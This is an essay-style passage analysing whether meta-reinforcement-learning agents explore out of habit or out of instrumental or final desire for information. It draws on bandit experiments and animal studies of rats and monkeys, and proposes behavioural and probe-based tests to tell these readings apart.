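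A network trained only to predict payouts should learn the average payout for each record of successes and failures, which would make it greedy. But Rentschler and Roberts cite research suggesting that a transformer's outputs can vary with the details of its context almost as if they were random samples. The same successes and failures in a different order might then lead to slightly different estimates. If the estimates vary most when there is little evidence, an agent that always picks the arm with the highest estimate will behave much as if it were using Thompson sampling. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that this works less well in Frozen Lake because the network has to estimate rewards further into the future, and its estimates capture the range of possible outcomes less accurately.

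Rentschler and Roberts' evidence for this mechanism comes from running the agent repeatedly on the same bandit, each time after filling its memory with randomly generated experience. The agent's choices differed between runs at first and later converged. However, a greedy agent with accurate estimates could show the same pattern, because different records would favor different arms at first and would tend to agree as evidence accumulated. The evidence would be more convincing if the agent's choices varied between histories that had the same number of successes and failures for each arm. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that the mechanism has no established theoretical basis and that their results may not extend to more complex tasks.

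It also can't explain every case of learned exploration. In the bandit with the informative arm, another arm always gives more reward, so no estimates within the possible range would make the informative arm look best for the next pull. Wang and colleagues' agent still pulled it first. The best explanation is still that the agent learned to give up immediate reward for the hint because its training counted later pulls.

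If Rentschler and Roberts are right about their bandit agent, it doesn't explore as a means to anything, and it would have no desire for information, whether instrumental or final. It resembles a diner who orders an unfamiliar dish because tonight he happens to think it will taste best. He learns something about the menu, but that isn't why he ordered. This supports only half of the habit claim, because a habit, as defined here, also doesn't depend on representing the outcome, and this agent chooses by estimating payouts. If it wants anything, it wants the next payout, and its exploration is a by-product of unsteady estimates.

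By Butlin's standard, this bandit system is arguably more like AlexNet, an image classifier, than like an agent. It learned to predict payouts by training on recordings of random play, so its own choices never affected what it saw next during training. Its training also counted only the immediate payout from each play.

### Linked and unlinked arms

If exploration is a habit, it should fail when the agent's circumstances change in ways its training did not prepare it for. Something like this happened to Wang and colleagues' agents. After training on bandits with linked arms, whose payout probabilities add up to 1, they did relatively badly on bandits with unrelated arms. This was true of all four sets of linked bandits that the researchers used for training.

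Suppose one arm has paid on seven of ten pulls. If the arms are linked, the other arm probably pays only about a third of the time, and the agent should leave it alone. If the arms are unrelated and every probability was equally likely at the start, the other arm has a one in three chance of being better. The bandits lasted for 100 pulls, so the agent should try it. An agent with a fixed routine of staying with any arm that pays more than half the time would miss this opportunity.

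An agent that wanted reward, looked ahead and wrongly believed that the arms were linked would do the same. A person who had played only linked machines might make this mistake for good instrumental reasons. Even if the agent never adjusts to unlinked arms, its behavior could come from either a false belief or a routine. Two arms that both pay often are evidence against the link, and a belief should respond to evidence. But the Bayes-optimal agent for linked bandits gives unlinked ones a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, so it would go on treating the arms as linked however long it played.

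The agents did adapt to different linked bandits. Agents trained on arms with reward probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 also did well when the probabilities could be any pair that added up to 1. On arms with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, they did at least about as well as agents trained on exactly those arms. They therefore had not just memorized a sequence of pulls, but a general routine, such as staying with whichever arm gives a reward more than half the time, would transfer just as well.

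### Choosing as if planning

An agent that plans ahead would be a better candidate for an instrumental desire. Wang and colleagues looked for signs of planning using a version of the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to distinguish planning from repeating whatever has been rewarded. The agent chooses left or right and arrives at one of two places, X or Y. Left leads to X three times out of four, and right leads to Y equally often. One place gives a point with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Which place is better varies from task to task, but the chances of reaching each place never change.

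The informative case is an unlikely arrival followed by a reward. Suppose the agent goes right, happens to arrive at X and gets a point. If it simply repeats actions that paid off, it will go right again. But the point suggests that X is the better place, and left is the better way to reach X. If X is indeed better, going left earns

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

points on average, and going right earns only 0.30. An agent that takes the routes into account should therefore switch to left. After an unlikely arrival at X without a reward, it should go right again.

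The trained agent's choices followed the planner's pattern, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free, meaning it adjusted the policy according to reward without building a model of the environment or looking ahead. This result counts against the inference that an agent trained by a simple algorithm can have only simple habits.

Wang and colleagues point out that this reply is limited. They cite research showing that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way, and they suspect that their own network works like this. To produce the pattern, the agent need only go left after a reward at X or a failure at Y, and otherwise go right. Since the routes never change, it can follow this rule without representing where left and right lead. The task also tests how the agent uses information that comes with its ordinary choices, not whether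 it would give up reward to get information.

Wang and colleagues also discuss a navigation experiment by other researchers that comes closer to exploration. The agent had to find a goal hidden in one of four alcoves of a maze, and the goal's location changed between tasks. The agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. After it had found the goal once, its estimate of future reward rose well before the goal came back into view. Part of the network apparently predicted reward from memory, which a bare habit doesn't require. But this prediction came after the agent had found the goal, and the CoinRun experiment showed that an agent's reward estimates don't necessarily determine what it does.

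More varied training may produce something closer to real planning. Wang and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes learned to approximate dynamic programming, a method that calculates the value of each place from the values of the places it leads to. Wang and colleagues expect meta-RL to produce procedures in a "grey area" between model-free and model-based learning.

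Researchers have more recently begun to look for plans in the internal activity of networks trained without a model, which can provide evidence that an agent's choices alone can't. If researchers can predict an agent's later moves from this activity, the network may contain a plan, though the activity might only reflect features of the maze that will trigger those moves. If they then alter the apparent plan without changing the maze, and the agent takes the altered route, they have evidence that it acts on the plan rather than responding directly to its surroundings.

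Even then, an agent could plan its route to a known exit and still look into side passages out of habit. For its exploration to be part of a plan, its network would have to represent a future in which the agent knows more and acts differently depending on what it found. For example, the network might represent that the agent will take the side passage on the next attempt if it leads out, and the old route if it doesn't.

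### Flexible habits and instrumental desires

A habit can be very flexible. In another bandit, Wang and colleagues let the payout probabilities change slowly in some tasks and quickly in others, and the agent could tell which kind it was in only from its rewards. Its choices fitted a higher learning rate when the probabilities changed quickly, so it gave more weight to recent results as older ones went out of date. This adjustment makes sense for an agent that wants reward, but a mapping from histories to actions can include it too. We therefore can't conclude that an agent has a desire just because its exploration depends on what has happened or stops at the right time.

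In an agent with a flexible habit, a history of not finding the exit leads directly to looking into the next passage. In an agent with an instrumental desire, the same history leads the agent to expect that looking will help it find the exit, and it looks because of that expectation. Anything that changes the expectation should then change the behavior, even if the agent never encountered that change in training. Habitual exploration should change only in response to cues that training has connected with it, or to very similar cues.

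Haas requires less than this for a desire. Haas proposes the valuational theory as an alternative to the reward-based theory. On the valuational theory, an organism desires something if it assigns reward or expected value to it, whether or not it is aware of doing so. Grinding coffee beans isn't rewarding in itself, but it has expected value because it leads to coffee, so a person can have an instrumental desire to grind them. An agent that enters side passages because it has stored a high expected value for doing so would have an instrumental desire to enter them, even if it can't represent what it might find. Much of what psychologists call habit would count as desire on this theory.

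Whether the theory applies depends on how the agent chooses actions. Rentschler and Roberts' agent picks the action with the highest estimated value. When training includes credit for later attempts, that value can include the benefit of what pulling an arm reveals, but like a Gittins index, it combines that benefit with the expected payout in a single number. The agent may therefore want to pull the arm without wanting information as such. Wang and colleagues' agents choose actions using a policy that is separate from their value estimates, so a high estimate for an informative action wouldn't show that the estimate caused the action.

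An agent's exploration can have a purpose even if the agent has no instrumental desire. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, distinguishes actions done without awareness of reasons from actions done because the agent is aware of reasons for them. Habitual exploration could be of the first kind and get its purpose from the part that later reward played in training. If so, "it looks around in order to find the exit" could be true of an agent that has no expectation of finding anything.

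## Experiments that could tell the readings apart

Animal psychologists have faced the same problem, since a rat can't explain why it explores. They changed something the animal might care about and checked whether its behavior changed too. Three of their experiments suggest tests for trained agents.

### Full rats in a new compartment

On Hull's theory, rats might explore because exploring has led them to food. Myers and Miller (1954) tested this in a box with two compartments. They fed hungry rats in one compartment and later, when the rats were full, let them press a bar to open the way to it. The rats learned to press, as expected if hunger had given them a new drive to reach the place. But rats that had never eaten there also learned to press. Myers and Miller titled their paper *Failure to Find a Learned Drive Based on Hunger; Evidence for Learning Motivated by "Exploration"*.

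The result shows that rats will work to enter a new place when they are not hungry and have never found food there. But they had eaten and explored elsewhere all their lives, so their interest in new places may still have come partly from finding food. They might also have wanted to leave the first compartment rather than enter the new one. Comparing hungry rats with full ones doesn't settle the matter either, since some experimenters found that hungry rats explored more and others found the opposite.

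*Visual stimulus complexity and food vs. food alone as rewards for rats* also cites Myers and Miller for the point that the reward of seeing something can wear off fairly quickly when trials are close together. A rat that stops exploring, or an artificial agent that stops exploring a small maze, may simply have seen enough for now, so its loss of interest is not in itself evidence that the interest was instrumental.

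### Food that has become disgusting

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, asked whether a rat presses a lever because it expects a particular food. Their hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing and received another kind whatever they did. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever but delivered no food.

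The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of the treatment can't explain the difference. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing led to something disgusting. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had learned about the food.

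This is good evidence that pressing was not purely a habit. But the rats only pressed less, so habit may still account for part of their behavior. We also can't tell from the experiment whether a rat wants food for its own sake, only that its pressing depends on the food.

Two later findings make devaluation harder to interpret. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry pressed less when tested full only if they had already eaten that food while full. Apparently they had to learn that the food was worth less to them in that state. In another experiment, rats had to make one response to get the chance to make a second, which brought food. After the food was paired with illness, the rats went to the food cup less but made both responses as often as before. One interpretation is that the goal of the first response was the second response, not the food. Exploration is also an early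 step in a chain, so an agent might explore to reach the next step and keep exploring as much as before when the final reward loses its value.

### Monkeys that want to know sooner

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, offered two monkeys information they could not use. On each trial, a monkey chose one of two colored targets by looking at it. A few seconds later it received either about a milliliter of water or 0.04 milliliters. The two amounts were equally likely whichever target it chose. One color led to a symbol that showed which amount was coming, and the other led to a random symbol. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative color about 80% of the time and the other chose it nearly always.

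The monkeys might have used the warning to prepare for the drink, for example by tensing their cheeks. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which a symbol always gave the answer 1.5 seconds before the water, whichever color the monkey had chosen. The monkeys could prepare equally well with either color, but they still preferred the one that told them sooner. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colors, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one. The switch counts against a fixed habit of looking at one color, and suggests that the information itself was reinforcing the choice.

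Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded 47 neurons, probably dopamine neurons, that responded to how much water was coming. These neurons tended to fire more for the target that led to information. For two randomly chosen trials, one with each target, a neuron fired faster for the informative target about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the reward-based theory of desire, a learning signal that responds to useless information is close to ideal evidence for a final desire.

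But the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how the information gets its value. Suppose the symbol for a large drink is worth 3 to the monkey, the symbol for a small one is worth −1, and a random symbol is worth 0. The informative color is then worth 1 on average, even if the monkey doesn't care about knowing. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* describes a related proposal by Iigaya and colleagues that animals savor an expected win and dread an expected loss, and that surprising news intensifies the feeling. If so, the monkey may want the information as a means to pleasant anticipation.

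The monkeys also gave up no water for the information, so this experiment isn't an example of animals sacrificing immediate reward for information, although Wang and colleagues cite it as one. Other research comes closer. According to *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, birds and some other animals appear willing to give up reward to learn the outcome in advance.

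The experiment also can't show where the preference came from. Outside the laboratory, information about food and water is usually useful, so monkeys could have inherited or acquired a preference for it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that the preference is useful because an animal that learns from predictive signals learns faster where such signals are plentiful. They add that standard models of dopamine learning assign no value to advance information, and that a popular version of temporal-difference learning avoids it. An artificial agent trained by such an algorithm might therefore have a slight tendency to avoid useless information, so we can't assume that an agent without curiosity would choose it exactly half the time.

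### Four tests for a trained agent

The same approach suggests four tests for an agent that has learned to explore. The experimenters first freeze its weights, so that only the inner loop can still learn. The agent's first choice in each task is the clearest measure because the inner loop has not yet learned from the results of that task. Adams and Dickinson's rats likewise had to choose without new experience of the food.

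- **Give the answer in advance.** The agent learns where the reward is before it has a chance to search.
- **Make the information unusable.** The agent can still find something out, but too late to act on it.
- **Charge a rising price.** The agent has to give up more and more task reward for the same information.
- **Make the task reward worthless.** The information still leads to the old reward, but the agent no longer has any use for that reward.

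The table shows what each of the four claims predicts if the agent understands the change and was not trained in the test situation.

| Source of exploration | Answer given in advance | Information unusable | Rising price | Task reward worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic appetite | Usually stops | Continues | Pays more than the information will earn | Continues |
| Instrumental desire | Stops | Stops | Pays up to what the information will earn | Stops |
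| Derived final desire | Stops | Continues | Pays more than the information will earn | Continues |
| Habit | Continues | Continues | Pays without regard to the price | Continues |
| Same prediction | All but habit | All but instrumental desire | Basic appetite and final desire | All but instrumental desire |

No single test is enough to tell the readings apart. An agent that keeps exploring when the task reward is worthless may have either a final desire for information or a habit. Giving the agent in advance the information it would find by exploring can distinguish the two, because an agent that wants information should stop once it has nothing left to find out, while a habit should persist. This is in effect Adams and Dickinson's test with information instead of food.

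A basic appetite and a derived final desire differ in origin, so no test of the finished agent's behavior can reliably tell them apart. We need the training record for that. The table has one partial exception, because a bonus may reward something other than information. For example, an agent trained with a bonus for rarely tried actions might try an arm even after learning exactly what reward it gives. Agents trained with a bonus can also keep exploring after the bonus is removed, so "continues" in the first row describes only behavior and doesn't show whether a desire remains.

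The predictions in the habit row are only as reliable as the assumption that the test situation is new to the agent. If training has connected the right responses with the right cues, a flexible habit can produce the behavior predicted in any other row.

### Telling the agent which arm pays

A first experiment could use the bandit with the informative arm. An agent that already knows which arm gives 5 points can earn 25 by pulling it five times. If it pulls the informative arm first anyway, it earns an average of 0.55 points on that pull and 20 on the other four. Its total is then 20.55, which is 4.45 points less, and the first pull only tells it what it already knew.

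Telling the agent which arm is the target is difficult. In this experiment, the agent that Wang and colleagues trained receives only its previous action, the reward that followed and the number of the current pull. Experimenters could add a light above the target arm, but a frozen network that has never seen the light can't interpret it. If the agent still pulled the informative arm, this would show that it hadn't understood the light, not that it was exploring out of habit.

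Experimenters could instead use a signal the agent already understands. Suppose they make the agent's first pull for it, on the target arm, and it sees a payout of 5. With four pulls left, the agent should keep pulling that arm. But in training, a payout of 5 nearly always meant that the agent should pull the same arm again, so an agent with a simple habit of repeating that pull would also pass. More training on the signal makes the agent more likely to understand the test, but also more likely to have learned the correct response by rote.

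A possible solution is to teach the agent separately what the light means. During training, it would sometimes play a bandit with ten ordinary arms, no informative arm and a light above the target. At other times it would play the usual bandit with the informative arm and no light. The light and the informative arm would first appear together in the test. The experimenters would also need a control in which the light is on and the informative arm is present but disabled. If the agent goes straight to the lit arm in the control, it understands the light in this setting. If it still pulls the informative arm whenever that arm is enabled, that is good evidence of a habit.

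The opposite result would be less informative, because an agent that goes straight to the light may only have a stronger habit of following lights. The experimenters could make the test harder by lighting several arms, one of which is the target. The separate training would also have to include several lit arms, so that the agent learns to search among them. The table shows the average total over five pulls for an agent that searches among the lit arms and for one that starts with the informative arm.

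| Arms lit | Search the lit arms | Informative arm first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20.55 |
| 2 | 23 | 20.55 |
| 3 | 21 | 20.55 |
| 4 | 19 | 20.55 |
| 5 | 17 | 20.55 |

An agent that wants only points should ignore the informative arm when up to three arms are lit and use it when four or more are, even with the discount factor of 0.8 that Wang and colleagues used in training. An agent that also wanted the answer for its own sake would use the informative arm with three arms lit if having the answer at once was worth more than 0.45 points to it. A habit of following lights or of starting with the informative arm would not explain a change in behavior between three and four lit arms.

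### The last pull and the price of a hint

The same bandit can test whether the agent seeks information it can't use. If the agent has one pull left and doesn't know the target, choosing the informative arm lowers its score by 0.85 points on average, and the information comes too late to use.

One pull may be too unusual, however, because the original agent always had five and knew the target by the last. A less drastic version, modeled on the monkey experiment, would let the agent choose between two buttons after the final pull. Neither affects its reward, but one reveals the target and the other gives a meaningless number. An agent with an instrumental desire has no reason to prefer either. But nothing in the outer loop would remove an arbitrary preference that doesn't affect reward, so a network might favor one button by accident. The experimenters should swap the buttons from task to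 task, let the agent find out which is which, and test several separately trained networks. They should also report each network's choices separately, as Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka did for their two monkeys, since an average can hide one network with a strong preference among several with none.

Accidental preferences are less of a problem if exploring carries a penalty. Rats, for example, will endure shocks from an electrified grid to explore. Experimenters could deduct points each time the agent uses the informative arm. If all pulls count equally, the agent should give up at most the difference between the points it would earn with the hint and without it.

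| Pulls left | Highest worthwhile price | With an extra 1 point for knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.55 | 10.55 |
| 4 | 7.55 | 8.55 |
| 3 | 5.15 | 6.15 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 3.35 |
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.15 |

An agent with a purely instrumental desire should follow the middle column. With one pull left, the experimenters would have to give it at least 0.85 points to take the hint. An agent with a mixed desire, like the father who wants his child to do well, should be willing to give up more points than the column shows, by about the same amount at every stage. An agent with a purely final desire would be willing to give up the same number of points however many pulls were left. The test could therefore measure how much of an agent's interest in information is final, which a yes-or-no test can't do.

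An agent might also overpay by mistake, because it misjudges how much the hint will help or fails to take the price into account. A second arm with the same price and payouts as the informative arm, but with payouts unrelated to the target, would help to check this. An agent that pays for this arm too is not buying information. Payment with one pull left is the best sign of a final desire, because the hint has no use by then and misjudging its usefulness should matter least.

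The agent again needs training to learn what prices and the countdown mean. If the training tasks have two to five pulls and a range of prices, the outer loop will push the agent's price limits toward the middle column, and the single-pull case can be saved for the test. But the limits fall steadily from 9.55 to 2.35 as the number of pulls drops from five to two, and a network that had learned only this pattern might extend it below zero without representing what a hint is for. So refusing the hint on the last pull would be weaker evidence than paying for it.

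### A reward the agent no longer needs

Devaluation is the hardest of the four tests to carry over, because a standard artificial agent has nothing like an appetite for food. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that such an agent receives its reward as a number through a dedicated channel. The value of a hamburger to an animal depends on whether the animal is hungry, but points in a video game don't fill the agent up or become something it can use later. They also observe that researchers studying devaluation have concentrated on how animals learn what leads to what, and have said little about how an outcome loses its value.

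The experimenters can't devalue the reward just by setting it to zero. Wang and colleagues' agents use their past rewards to work out which arm is best, so removing the reward would also remove that information. And if nothing earned points, an agent would lose none by exploring, so even one that had explored only for points would have no reason to stop unless it had something better to do.

A version closer to the rat experiment would use two kinds of points, red and blue. A signal at the start of each task would indicate which kinds count toward the agent's reward, much as hunger and thirst indicate what an animal needs. In some training tasks, the agent would choose between red and blue prizes and learn to ignore whichever didn't count. In others, an informative arm would reveal the location of a large red prize, and red would always count. In the test, the arm would still reveal the location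 of the red prize, but only blue would count.

An agent with an instrumental desire should skip the informative arm and collect blue points. If it pulls the arm, the experimenters should check whether it also ignores red prizes in plain view. Like letting the rats eat the food while full, this tests whether the agent has learned how the signal changes the value of red. If the agent ignores red prizes but still pulls the arm that reveals where the red one is, it either has a final desire for information, is acting out of habit, or is pursuing the next step in a chain, as the rats may have done.

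### Tests that researchers have already come close to

None of the experiments on artificial agents in the earlier sections was designed to separate all four claims, though several resemble one of these tests. Others may exist, because the 2025 and 2026 research on meta-RL and language agents has not been searched for such tests, including choices to give up reward for useless information. When DeepMind's AdA watched a demonstration, which gave it something like the answer in advance, it stopped trying out objects if the rule was simple. The agents that kept collecting keys they had no chests for were pursuing a means that had lost its use, but keys are not information. Rentschler and Roberts made information useless by giving the agents a single attempt at each task, but they reported the agents' reward. They could have tested motivation by offering the agents an informative arm with a lower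 reward and counting how often the agents pulled it.

Some of these tests would be easier to run on language models, because experimenters could explain the situation in words instead of training the model to understand a signal such as a light. They could give a model with a search engine the answer to a question, tell it that its final answer has already been submitted, or deduct part of its score for each search. But a model that stopped searching might only be following what it took to be an instruction, and one that kept searching might be imitating the curious people in its training text or following the pattern of its earlier tasks. A better test would leave the model free to search or not, and would never mention curiosity.

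### Changing what the network represents

Behavioral tests change the agent's situation and depend on the agent detecting the change. Researchers can also look for the relevant states inside the network and change those directly. They would first train a small separate program, called a probe, to estimate from the network's activity how likely the agent takes each arm to be the target and how much reward it expects. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains this information, but the agent may not use it. When Mikulik and colleagues translated memory states into those of an optimal agent, the translation often worked about as well for untrained networks as for trained ones.

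The next step is to take an agent that doesn't know the target and change the activity that appears to represent its uncertainty, so that it resembles the activity of an agent that does know. If the agent then skips the informative arm, its search depends on that activity. Researchers would have to compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, since any large enough disturbance might interrupt the search. The result would count against a rigid habit of pulling the informative arm first, but not against a flexible habit that depends on uncertainty. It also wouldn't distinguish instrumental from final desires, because both depend on the agent's uncertainty.

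To tell an instrumental desire for information from a final one, researchers could leave the agent's uncertainty alone and change what it expects the information to bring. They might alter its representation of how many pulls remain, or of the target's reward. If the agent no longer expects to gain anything from knowing the target, an instrumental desire should disappear and a final one should remain. The agent's training must have given it a representation that researchers can alter. In the original bandit the target's reward is always 5, so the network may not represent it separately. The altered representation would also have to influence the agent's choices, which the critic's estimates in CoinRun apparently did not do.

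The monkey experiment suggests another internal test. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka identified neurons that signaled the value of water, then found that the same neurons responded to an offer of information. In a trained network, researchers could look for a feature that carries the error in expected points and drives learning within the task, then offer the agent information after its last pull. A response in that feature would be much better evidence of a final desire than a response in one that only registers how informative an option is, since an agent that wants information only as a means must also keep track of where to find it. In monkeys, neurons in the parietal cortex signal how informative a glance will be, independently of the reward it leads to.

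A response in the right feature would still need a further check. Points followed the offer of information throughout training, so the network may be predicting points out of habit, even when none will follow. Researchers could repeat the offer many times within one long task that never gives points for it. If the network can learn within the task that the offer brings no points, a response based on a mistaken prediction should fade, while a response to the information itself should last as long as each offer reveals something new.
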